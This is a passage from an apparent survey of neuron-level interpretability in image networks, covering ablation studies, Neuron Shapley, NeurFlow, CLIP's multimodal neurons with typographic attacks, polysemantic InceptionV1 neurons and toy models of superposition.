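Without such pressure, the neurons of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35. A neuron with that score responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the rest. Reducing the average to 0.22 raised accuracy on new pictures from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was about the same as in the original network when the average was 0.12, a score at which a neuron responds only about 1.3 times as strongly to its top class. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity about twentyfold while losing only about 2% in accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested, and ResNet18's accuracy eventually fell to about 25%.

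A network could meet the new training goal by moving class information from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations. These also became less selective in most layers, but they stayed about as selective as before in the last two convolutional layers. A group of neurons near the output can therefore carry a clear signal for a class even when each neuron carries only a weak one.

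This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without neurons devoted to particular classes, but not that normally trained ones do. A normally trained network may depend heavily on its bed neuron, even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one. The experiment also concerns only classes, so a classifier might still need neurons for simpler features such as edges, fur and wheels.

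### Twenty neurons for a ski resort

In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues combined ablation with the labels from Network Dissection. For each of 365 kinds of scene, they removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much accuracy on that scene fell. They then removed sets of neurons. They used training pictures for the ranking but new pictures to measure the effect of removing sets, so that neurons that had seemed important by luck would not exaggerate the results.

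The four highest-ranked neurons for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. In the table, accuracy on ski resorts measures how well the network tells them from other scenes, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on all scenes measures how often it chooses the correct scene from 365, where guessing would score 0.27%.

| Neurons in the layer | Ski resorts | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
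| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the fall in accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% means that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the removal and about 7% after it. Accuracy on the other scenes barely changed. The pattern was similar across all 365 scenes. Removing the top 20 neurons for a scene reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6 points.

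These are among the clearest results for collaborative neurons, since each group is nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for recognising its scene. But the neurons in a group detect different concepts, such as snow, mountains, houses and trees for a ski resort. Combining these concepts is different from having several neurons for snow. The ablations do not show how many neurons encode snow, because "snow" is not one of the network's output labels.

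Bau and colleagues tested a concept like this more directly in a network that generates pictures, because the concept appears in its output. In a generator of church scenes, they removed the 20 neurons whose activity best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings remained. This is direct evidence that the group encodes one concept, although the remaining trees suggest that the group was incomplete. A classifier may also organise its neurons differently from a generator.

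The scene classifier also shares neurons between classes. Four top neurons for each of 365 scenes makes 1,460 places, and there are only 512 neurons to fill them, so some sharing is unavoidable. Bau and colleagues found that the more scenes a neuron was in the top four for, the better it tended to match a labelled concept. A neuron may therefore serve many scenes because it detects one thing well, such as trees, that many scenes contain.

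### Shapley values for a whole network

Ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one alone can miss redundant neurons, like A and B with the low threshold. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) addresses this with Shapley values, which HINT also uses, but applies them to the network's own performance. In the low-threshold example, A adds nothing if B is present but everything if B is absent, so each neuron scores 0.5 instead of zero.

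Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 neurons before the output layer of Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet. The procedure puts the neurons in a random order and removes them one by one, fixing each at its average output. The drop in accuracy at each step is one sample of that neuron's value, and the procedure averages the samples over many orders. Two shortcuts make this affordable:

- Once accuracy falls below a set level, the procedure stops and counts the remaining neurons as adding nothing in that order.
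- It stops sampling a neuron once it is confident that the neuron is, or is not, among the 100 most valuable.

In tests on a smaller network, each shortcut made the calculation about ten times faster.

Removing the ten neurons with the highest values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random neurons had no effect. These neurons are more like bottlenecks than a group that represents one concept. Many of the top 100 are in early layers, where the important neurons respond to general properties such as white or black areas and vertical stripes. Damage there affects nearly everything later layers compute.

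To study single classes, Ghorbani and Zou first excluded the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 of the remaining neurons greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise that class but left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing just ten reduced accuracy to 20%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. They tested each class on only 25 pictures, so at 8% the network still recognised two carousels.

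One important neuron for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. One important neuron for dumbbells responds to their shape, and another responds to people with visible arms, who often appear in the same photographs. As with ski resorts, the important neurons for a class respond to different concepts. Removing neurons chosen by Shapley value also did more damage than removing neurons chosen by the effect of removing each one alone. This suggests that interactions between neurons matter, as they would if some neurons were redundant.

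Even so, Neuron Shapley probably undervalues redundant neurons. Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its neurons are removed at random, so a sample rarely removes both members of a redundant pair. If the network fails after losing 1,500 of its 17,216 neurons, each member of such a pair would get less than a twentieth of the score of an equally useful neuron with no backup. The method is therefore better at finding neurons the network cannot replace than at finding every neuron that encodes a concept.

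### Tracing groups through the layers with NeurFlow

NeurFlow, introduced earlier, looks for the "core" neurons in one layer that a neuron in the next layer depends on. Cao and colleagues start with the output neuron for a class and work backwards. They cut pictures of the class into patches of three sizes. If $V_a$ is the set of 50 patches that most activate neuron $a$, and $V_a^S$ is the new top 50 after removing a set $S$ of neurons from the previous layer, the core neurons are

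$$S_a = \arg\min_{|S| \le \tau} \left| V_a^S \cap V_a \right|$$

This is the set of at most $\tau$ neurons whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches in the top 50. The limit $\tau$ is usually 16.

To estimate this set, NeurFlow scores each earlier neuron with integrated gradients, which average its influence on the target as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. It keeps the neurons with the largest absolute scores and repeats the process for each of them. Cao and colleagues compared the chosen sets with 100 random sets for each of 50 target neurons. Removing a random set seldom changed the top patches more than removing the chosen set did, and when it did, the difference was negligible. They also made a harder comparison, with neurons chosen by the size of their connecting weights. NeurFlow's choices displaced about four more of the 50 patches than these did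 in ResNet50, but less than one more in GoogLeNet.

NeurFlow groups core neurons that have similar patches, then links each group to groups in the next layer. The strength of a link is the total influence of the earlier group's neurons on the patches that define the later group. The linked groups form a tree leading to the class label.

In the accuracy tests described earlier, Cao and colleagues removed the core neurons or kept only those, with a limit of 4, 8 or 16 core neurons for each target neuron. A layer can contain more core neurons than the limit because different targets may have different ones. Keeping only the core neurons gave unstable results with a limit of 4, but reduced accuracy only slightly in most layers with a limit of 20 or 24, so fairly small sets are enough for the network to recognise a given class.

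The set of neurons identified as important depends partly on the method used to find them. Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow's core neurons with those chosen by two other methods, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical sets. For ResNet50, the score was 0.72 with NeuronMCT but only 0.49 with NeuCEPT. For GoogLeNet, it was 0.79 with NeuronMCT and 0.56 with NeuCEPT. If several neurons carry similar information, different methods could choose different ones, and each choice could still pass an accuracy test.

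NeurFlow's scores also become less reliable for larger groups. A single neuron's score had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the change in the target's top patches in every layer tested. Cao and colleagues scored sets of neurons by adding the individual scores, and the correlation weakened as the sets grew towards 50. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because the effect of removing redundant neurons together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Comparing the joint effect with that sum for each of NeurFlow's groups would help show whether its members are backups for one another or each contribute something different.

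## One concept in photographs, drawings and words: CLIP's multimodal neurons

Most of the networks in the earlier sections learned from photographs labeled from a fixed list. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and some of its neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. The images that activate such a neuron look nothing alike, but a person can often say what they have in common. CLIP's ability to read also makes the model easy to test, because anyone can write a word on a picture and check whether the predicted label changes.

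### Matching pictures to text

CLIP has two halves. One turns a picture $I$ into a list of numbers, $u(I)$, and the other turns a piece of text $t$ into a list of the same length, $v(t)$. The score for a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{u(I)\cdot v(t)}{\|u(I)\|\,\|v(t)\|}$$

During training, an algorithm adjusts both halves so that each picture scores high with its own caption and low with the captions of other pictures. The training set contained 400 million pairs, according to *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022).

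CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a sentence written for each class, such as "A photo of a husky", and choosing the class whose sentence scores highest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. They can also train a linear classifier on the output of CLIP's picture half.

CLIP learned to read without separate training in reading, probably because text in a picture often helps to predict the caption. A neuron in the half of CLIP that processes images "responds to a word" if it fires when the word appears in the image.

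### The "Halle Berry" neuron

A 2005 study by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found the human neuron that responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her name. Its subjects were eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in memory. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (Kim, Hannan and Kenyon, 2017) summarises the study and adds that the neuron responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman but not to other images of Catwoman.

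Kim and colleagues had looked for such neurons in an artificial network four years before the work on CLIP. Their network reconstructed a photograph of a face and an image of the person's printed name from one shared layer of 512 neurons. Active neurons in the layer suppressed others that represented similar things. In the trained network, 306 of the 512 neurons responded to both faces and names, compared with 27 in a more conventional network. Neuron 326 fired when the network was given either Berry's face or her name on its own, and a simple threshold on its activation identified her face with nearly 90% accuracy. But the researchers had added extra pictures of Berry to make such a neuron more likely, and every face in the training set came with its name in the same font. CLIP instead learned its associations from images and captions collected from the internet.

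Some researchers are wary of the comparison with the brain. In their course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) point out that CLIP has to extract meaning from pictures to match them with captions, so they aren't surprised that it represents meaning. They are surprised that single neurons represent some of it. They also report that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the researchers on the 2005 study, now has doubts about that line of work.

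Choksi and colleagues compared several networks with brain scans of five people who had looked at 50 pictures. As a group, networks trained on more than one kind of data matched activity in the hippocampus better than networks trained on pictures or text alone. But the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant, and brain scans can't show the activity of single neurons. The study is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's neurons resemble human ones.

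### Finding what makes a neuron fire

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP. They focused on a mid-sized version, RN50-x4, where this layer has about 2,560 neurons. They looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most, and made images of English words to find which words activated it most.

They also used a new form of feature visualisation. The usual method tends to show only one of a neuron's triggers, or to blend several into a meaningless image. Goh and colleagues instead steered the search towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a probe on an early layer to distinguish pictures with that theme from ordinary pictures, and then adjusted an image $x$ to maximise

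$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is the early layer's activations, $f(g(x))$ is the resulting activation of the neuron, and $w$ is the probe's weights. The symbol $\odot$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. The first term rewards anything that makes the neuron fire. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each early activation affects the neuron, so the second term favours activations that fit the theme and also matter to the neuron. With the face theme, the happiness neuron produced smiles. Since the researcher chooses the theme, the result shows that the neuron can respond to such a face, not how often it does so in ordinary pictures.

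For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues studied pictures from the full range of activations, not just the strongest. They divided each neuron's range into equal bands and collected a fixed number of pictures from each band. They had to search through millions of pictures to fill the most extreme bands. A person then sorted the collected pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

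### The Spider-Man neuron and the Donald Trump neuron

Besides the costume, the drawings and the word "spider", the Spider-Man neuron (number 244) responds to the name of the hero's alter ego, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. The evidence comes from the pictures and words that activate it most and from its feature visualisations. Goh and colleagues did not publish a breakdown by activation level for this neuron, so their results don't show what share of its activity concerns Spider-Man, real spiders or something else.

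"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every version of CLIP. It fires for photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and for political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures, and over 90% of those that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

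That figure covers only very strong activations, which are rare. It also doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses, and missed pictures were the problem with Gale and colleagues' butterfly neuron. To address this, Goh and colleagues searched the internet for pictures of 11 well-known people giving speeches. The neuron responded most to Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced values at least four standard deviations below zero. But the network turns negative values into zero before passing them on, so later layers receive the same value from the neuron as they do for a picture that leaves it at zero.

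A neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures for what they call the East Africa neuron. It fired most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, were mostly related to ethnicity. The country name it responded to most was Ghana, which is in West Africa, so the neuron's name may also be wrong. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network, and that the inputs that activate it less strongly are often quite different from those that activate it most.

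### Emotions and classes as sums of neurons

CLIP recognises many more people than it has neurons for people. According to Goh and colleagues, it represents most of them by combining neurons. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. CLIP represents emotions in a similar way. It has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has many more words for emotions.

To find the combination for a word, Goh and colleagues approximated CLIP's score as a weighted sum of the activations in the last convolutional layer. If they ignore where things are in the picture, the score is proportional to

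$$x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the neurons' activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the text and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. For any sentence, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives each neuron a weight. They did this for three sentences about each emotion, such as "i am feeling jealous", and used a method that keeps only the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others. One result was

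$$\text{intimate} = \text{soft smile} + \text{heart} - \text{sick}$$

Suppose for simplicity that the three weights are 1, 1 and −1. If a picture of a couple activates the smile neuron at 0.8 and the heart neuron at 0.5, it scores 1.3 for "intimate". If the couple is in a hospital and the picture also activates the sick neuron at 0.7, the score falls to 0.6. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reductive idea of intimacy, since it excludes tender moments with a loved one who is ill.

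The same neuron can appear in several sums. "Jealous" was represented as success plus grumpy, and "bored" as relaxed plus grumpy. The grumpy neuron therefore collaborates with a different neuron in each case, and it is multimodal in HINT's sense because it contributes to both emotions. A neuron that mainly responds to prisons helps represent "persecuted".

These sums are simplified, and Goh and colleagues edited them by hand to remove neurons that respond to pairs of letters. They also tested each published sum by raising the activation of its most important neuron while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word rose. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects the score, though it tests only one term of each sum.

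For ImageNet classes, they trained a linear classifier that could use only about three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of pictures. That is poor for a modern classifier but remarkable for so few neurons, since five random guesses would include the correct class 0.5% of the time. Neurons for birds gave evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and other species, and there were similar neurons for dogs and stringed instruments. Wang and colleagues found neurons for broad categories in networks trained only on narrow labels. CLIP seems to have them too, although it learned from neither ImageNet's labels nor WordNet's hierarchy.

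Some things CLIP recognises are harder to break down into individual neurons. In its announcement of the findings, OpenAI reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. The researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a clear sum such as "California" plus "city". They suspect the information is in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

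### Words that change the predicted class

If a neuron responds to a written word much as it does to the object the word names, writing the word on a picture should make CLIP classify the picture as that object. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. One neuron they studied responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". When they wrote dollar signs over a picture of a dog, the classifier labelled it a piggy bank.

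To measure how often such attacks work, they wrote a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The classifier was a linear one trained on CLIP's output, and it had labelled 74.2% of the pictures correctly before the attack. An attack counted as successful if it changed the top class to the intended one. The table gives the results for four attacks:

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
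|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks worked 97% of the time. The meaning of the text must be responsible, because covering 7% of a picture could cause errors by hiding things, but would rarely make CLIP classify a thousand different pictures as piggy banks. Goh and colleagues selected the words used in these attacks because they worked well, so the average word would probably do much worse.

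Some of the attacks are better evidence about neurons than others. Goh and colleagues found the attacks for piggy banks, waste containers and Siamese cats by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. These attacks confirmed a prediction about how a neuron's triggers would affect the output. The team found the shark attack by trying the names of ImageNet classes one by one, so it shows that CLIP responds to written words but not which neurons are involved.

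Even the first kind changes the picture rather than the neuron. The text "$$$" may activate many neurons that favour piggy banks, not just the finance neuron. Switching off the finance neuron and repeating the attack would be a more direct test. If the success rate stayed at 36%, the attack would not depend on that neuron, perhaps because others respond to the same text.

### One concept or several

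Goh and colleagues compare their neurons to topics. On this view, the Spider-Man neuron detects a topic to which spiders, the word "spider" and Peter Parker all belong to different degrees. This describes the Trump neuron reasonably well, since it responds to people roughly according to how closely they are associated with him. The comparison also makes "one concept" a loose standard, because almost any two things share some topic.

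Other neurons respond to more than one concept. Goh and colleagues found one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They call such neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap in one format, here spelling, and the neuron also responds to each concept in other formats, where they are distinct. They suggest that these neurons may be left over from early in training, when CLIP could not yet tell the words apart, but they have not ruled out coincidence. The Spider-Man neuron might have a similar history, since a spider and a man in a red and blue costume look quite different but their names share a word.

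Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the layer to estimate how many have unrelated triggers. They judged 38 to be interpretable and nine (18%) to be polysemantic, with unrelated triggers that each made sense. They could not interpret the other three. Because the sample is small, the true share of polysemantic neurons could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The 38 interpretable neurons do not all respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and words. Some neurons in the layer respond mainly to text, such as the letters "-ing", so the share that respond to all three formats is unknown. The neurons in the paper's diagrams can't be used to estimate it, because the researchers chose and named them by hand.

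Wang and colleagues would classify these neurons differently. CLIP's bird neurons help to recognise eagles and magpies, so they would count as multimodal under HINT even if they respond only to birds. The Spider-Man neuron might have only one high score, for spider, because HINT's hierarchy does not include comic-book heroes. The neuron behind the "trash" attack is multimodal in both senses. It responds to waste containers in pictures and to their names in text, but also to necklaces, so it is polysemantic too. HINT could have found that the neuron responds to both waste containers and necklaces, but it does not test whether a neuron responds to written words.

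### Newer versions of CLIP and finer parts of a neuron

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined, but all of these versions used convolutional networks, and feature visualisation worked badly on the largest. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied versions that use vision transformers. They measured a neuron's effect by tracing its output through the later attention heads, which combine information from different patches, to CLIP's final list of numbers. They then described this effect as a sum of words. One neuron's words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", which might all belong to the topic of expensive vehicles, but longer descriptions of the same neuron also included a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

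Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether such overlaps affect CLIP's predictions. For a task such as telling dogs from deer, they took the 100 neurons that most influence the choice and listed other words associated with these neurons. A language model used the words to write descriptions of scenes with a dog, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. On average, CLIP labelled 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures "deer", compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons. In the other four tasks, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 out of 100, still higher than with any of the alternatives they tried. These attacks resemble the typographic ones but use unrelated objects instead of text.

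When Gandelsman and colleagues fixed all the neurons in one layer at their average outputs, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they removed only the part of the neurons' effect that passes through later attention heads, and left the rest of the calculation unchanged, accuracy fell to 29.6%. Removing less did more damage because the later layers could not compensate. The researchers say that many neurons encode the same concept and can make up for one another. The experiment shows compensation somewhere in the network, but since it affected the whole layer at once, it doesn't show that neurons within the layer back each other up.

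They also averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons most relevant to a class to mark the object in ImageNet pictures. This method labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, slightly more than the best earlier method (76.5%). A large group of neurons together can therefore locate an object well, although they did not show that all 200 were necessary.

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to the convolutional versions and divided each neuron's effect into smaller parts. In these versions, several attention heads combine the last layer's activations. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

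$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I)\Big)\, w^{n,h}$$

where $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the weight the head gives to that position, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed list of numbers that one can compare with CLIP's lists for words. Neuron 624 fires for butterflies in general, while the pictures with the largest contribution through head 21 mostly show butterflies on clothing.

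Bu and Gandelsman report that accuracy stayed at 70.7% when they replaced each neuron-head contribution with a multiple of one fixed direction. This follows from the formula, because $w^{n,h}$ is the same for every picture. Their result for whole neurons is more informative. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and to 70.0% with four. A neuron's effect on the output therefore depends on which heads pick up its activity, even if a person would give the neuron a single name. Dividing neurons by head reduces the mixing of concepts, but some neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic.

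## One neuron for cat faces and car fronts: InceptionV1

CLIP has some polysemantic neurons, but the best-known example is in an older network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. InceptionV1 also has a group of neurons that mainly detect dogs but together represent cars, so they are both polysemantic and collaborative. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such neurons, but the evidence from image classifiers doesn't yet single one out.

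### Why one image can hide the cars

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier essay that Olah co-wrote, explains that if the program starts with random noise and adjusts it without constraints, it produces a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a real photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step, so that fine noise no longer activates the neuron strongly.

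An image made this way usually shows only one of a neuron's triggers. Suppose a neuron's activation could reach 10 for a cat's face and 9 for the front of a car. Once the image starts to look like a cat, making it more like a cat raises the activation at every step, so the program keeps doing so and never produces a car.

The essay's solution is to make several images at once and push them to differ. For each image $a$, the program computes a table $G_a$ with one entry for every pair of neurons $i$ and $j$ in a layer:

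$$G_{a,ij} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p)$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $p$. The entry is high if the two neurons fire strongly in the same places, wherever those places are, so the table describes the image's textures more than its layout. The "diversity term" compares these tables:

$$C = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

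where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a table out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two images' tables, and the minus sign makes $C$ higher when the images differ. The program maximises $C$ together with the neuron's activation.

For one neuron in layer mixed4a, the usual method produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Adding the diversity term produced some images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur. Real pictures that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture closely resembled dog fur. For neuron 55, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars.

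The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes makes the images differ by adding unrelated things, such as eyes. It is therefore important to check the images against real pictures that activate the neuron.

Olah and colleagues argue that neuron 55 does not detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. Its visualisations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. Two headlights and a grille are arranged rather like a face, which might explain the car fronts but not the legs. Mu and Andreas did find other neurons whose oddly mixed labels had a pattern in common. Testing neuron 55 on images of cars with the headlights painted out would show how much the resemblance to faces matters.

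### Attempts to separate and count triggers

A year before the diversity term, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to show each of a neuron's triggers by starting from different kinds of real pictures. They point out that an earlier study had usually reached the same final image from different random starting points. Their method, which they applied to a version of AlexNet, has four steps:

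1. Collect pictures that activate the neuron. For a neuron in a hidden layer, they used the top 1,000 of 50,000 pictures.
2. Describe each picture by the activations of a whole layer, and reduce that description to a point on a flat map where similar pictures lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster, and use this blurred average instead of noise as the starting point for feature visualisation.

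The triggers for the "grocery store" output neuron were rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from a car park. In the first two hidden layers, each neuron's triggers did not differ noticeably from one another. From the third layer onwards they differed more and more, at first in pose and colour and later in the kind of object.

One neuron in a late layer seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 pictures that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it might detect "something underwater". They couldn't tell whether it responds to one abstract concept or several separate ones, even after trying two other visualisation methods. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to the figure showing this neuron, though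 a neuron for underwater scenes would arguably not be polysemantic.

The method can't count a neuron's triggers, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters themselves. It can also miss triggers. In one case, the starting images showed a photocopier and a truck, but both ended up as a yellow dog.

Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, did try to measure how "multi-faceted" neurons are. For every neuron in the convolutional layers of VGG16, Sadeghi took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most and counted how many came from each category. The neuron's score was

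$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{\text{flatness}}{\text{sparsity}}$$

where flatness is high if the pictures are spread evenly over many categories, and sparsity is high if they are concentrated in a few. The average score was 0.53 and the highest was 0.63, so no neuron stood far above the average. The proportion of multi-faceted neurons fell in later layers, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found.

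The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. An early-layer neuron that detects horizontal edges might have top pictures from 80 categories. It would count as multi-faceted by Sadeghi's measure, although a person would say it detects one thing. Neuron 55's top pictures might come from only a few breeds of cat and a few types of car, so it would look fairly specialised by the same measure. Sadeghi also judged neurons by comparing them with the average, so the counts can't show how common polysemantic neurons are.

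### A car detector spread over dog neurons

A network's weights can show how a neuron comes to respond to several things. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways. Over three layers, neurons in each pathway suppress those in the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. These later neurons are multifaceted but not polysemantic, because both of their triggers are dog heads.

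Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer mixed4c that responds cleanly to cars, which it detects by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, its output goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than to a similar car neuron as one might expect.

These neurons are collaborative for cars because no single one represents cars cleanly, and each is polysemantic because it responds to both dogs and cars. HINT would probably list them under both concepts. But HINT might list a neuron under "car" only because its inactivity helps identify cars, whereas the weights here show that cars activate the dog neurons.

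A later layer can still tell dogs from cars if they activate the neurons in different patterns. Suppose three neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and a car activates all three. A later neuron that fires only when all three are active would respond to cars but not to a single dog. It would make mistakes if dogs of all three breeds appeared together, or if a dog sat in front of a car.

Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. They think it lets the network save neurons for more important tasks. They also argue that the mixing is not just a failure to separate cars from dogs, since the network had already separated them one layer earlier. The circuit is better evidence than a list of top pictures because it shows where the second trigger came from. But it is only one circuit in one network, and the weights alone don't show how much InceptionV1 relies on these neurons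 to recognise cars. Switching them off as a group and measuring accuracy on cars and dogs would test that.

Mixed neurons also make circuits much harder to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight has to stand for 25 possible relationships.

### Families of curve detectors

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also work as a group, but in a simpler way. Each responds to the same kind of curve at a different orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees. When Olah and colleagues gradually rotated a picture that activated one curve detector, that detector's activation fell and the detector for the next orientation began to fire.

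Because neighbouring ranges overlap, several neurons together can indicate an orientation more precisely than one. Suppose one neuron responds most to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 45. If a curve activates them at 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted average of the two angles is 18 degrees. From either neuron alone, you couldn't tell whether the curve was faint or at a slightly different angle.

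Unlike the dog neurons that also help represent cars, a curve detector doesn't respond to a second, unrelated feature, and a person can describe the whole family of curve detectors in one sentence. Whether these neurons are collaborative depends on the concept. The whole family is collaborative for "curve", but only one or two neurons matter for "curve at 45 degrees".

The evidence for these neurons is unusually thorough. Olah and colleagues tested them with visualisations, real pictures, artificial curves and rotated pictures, then examined the weights leading into and out of them. They also used their understanding of the circuit to set the weights of a new detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They can't rule out rare additional triggers. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, so such families are not unique to one network.

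### Superposition in a toy model

To test whether superposition can occur at all, researchers need a network whose true features they know. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks that had to compress a list of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b)$$

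Here $x$ is the original list, $h$ is the compressed version and $x'$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and $b$ is a list of constants. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When $S$ is high, the features are "sparse", meaning that each is usually absent.

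When all 20 features were always present, a network with room for five stored the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important features.

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a layer has two neurons for three features, dog, car and bird, and each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). The network can store the features in three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

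$$\text{dog} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\;0.87), \qquad \text{bird} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To read a feature back, it multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero. (The constants $b$ are zero here.) The overlap between any two directions is

$$(1)(-0.5) + (0)(0.87) = -0.5$$

so each feature that is present lowers the reading for the other two by 0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

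| Present | Neuron values | Readings for dog, car, bird | After removing negatives | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

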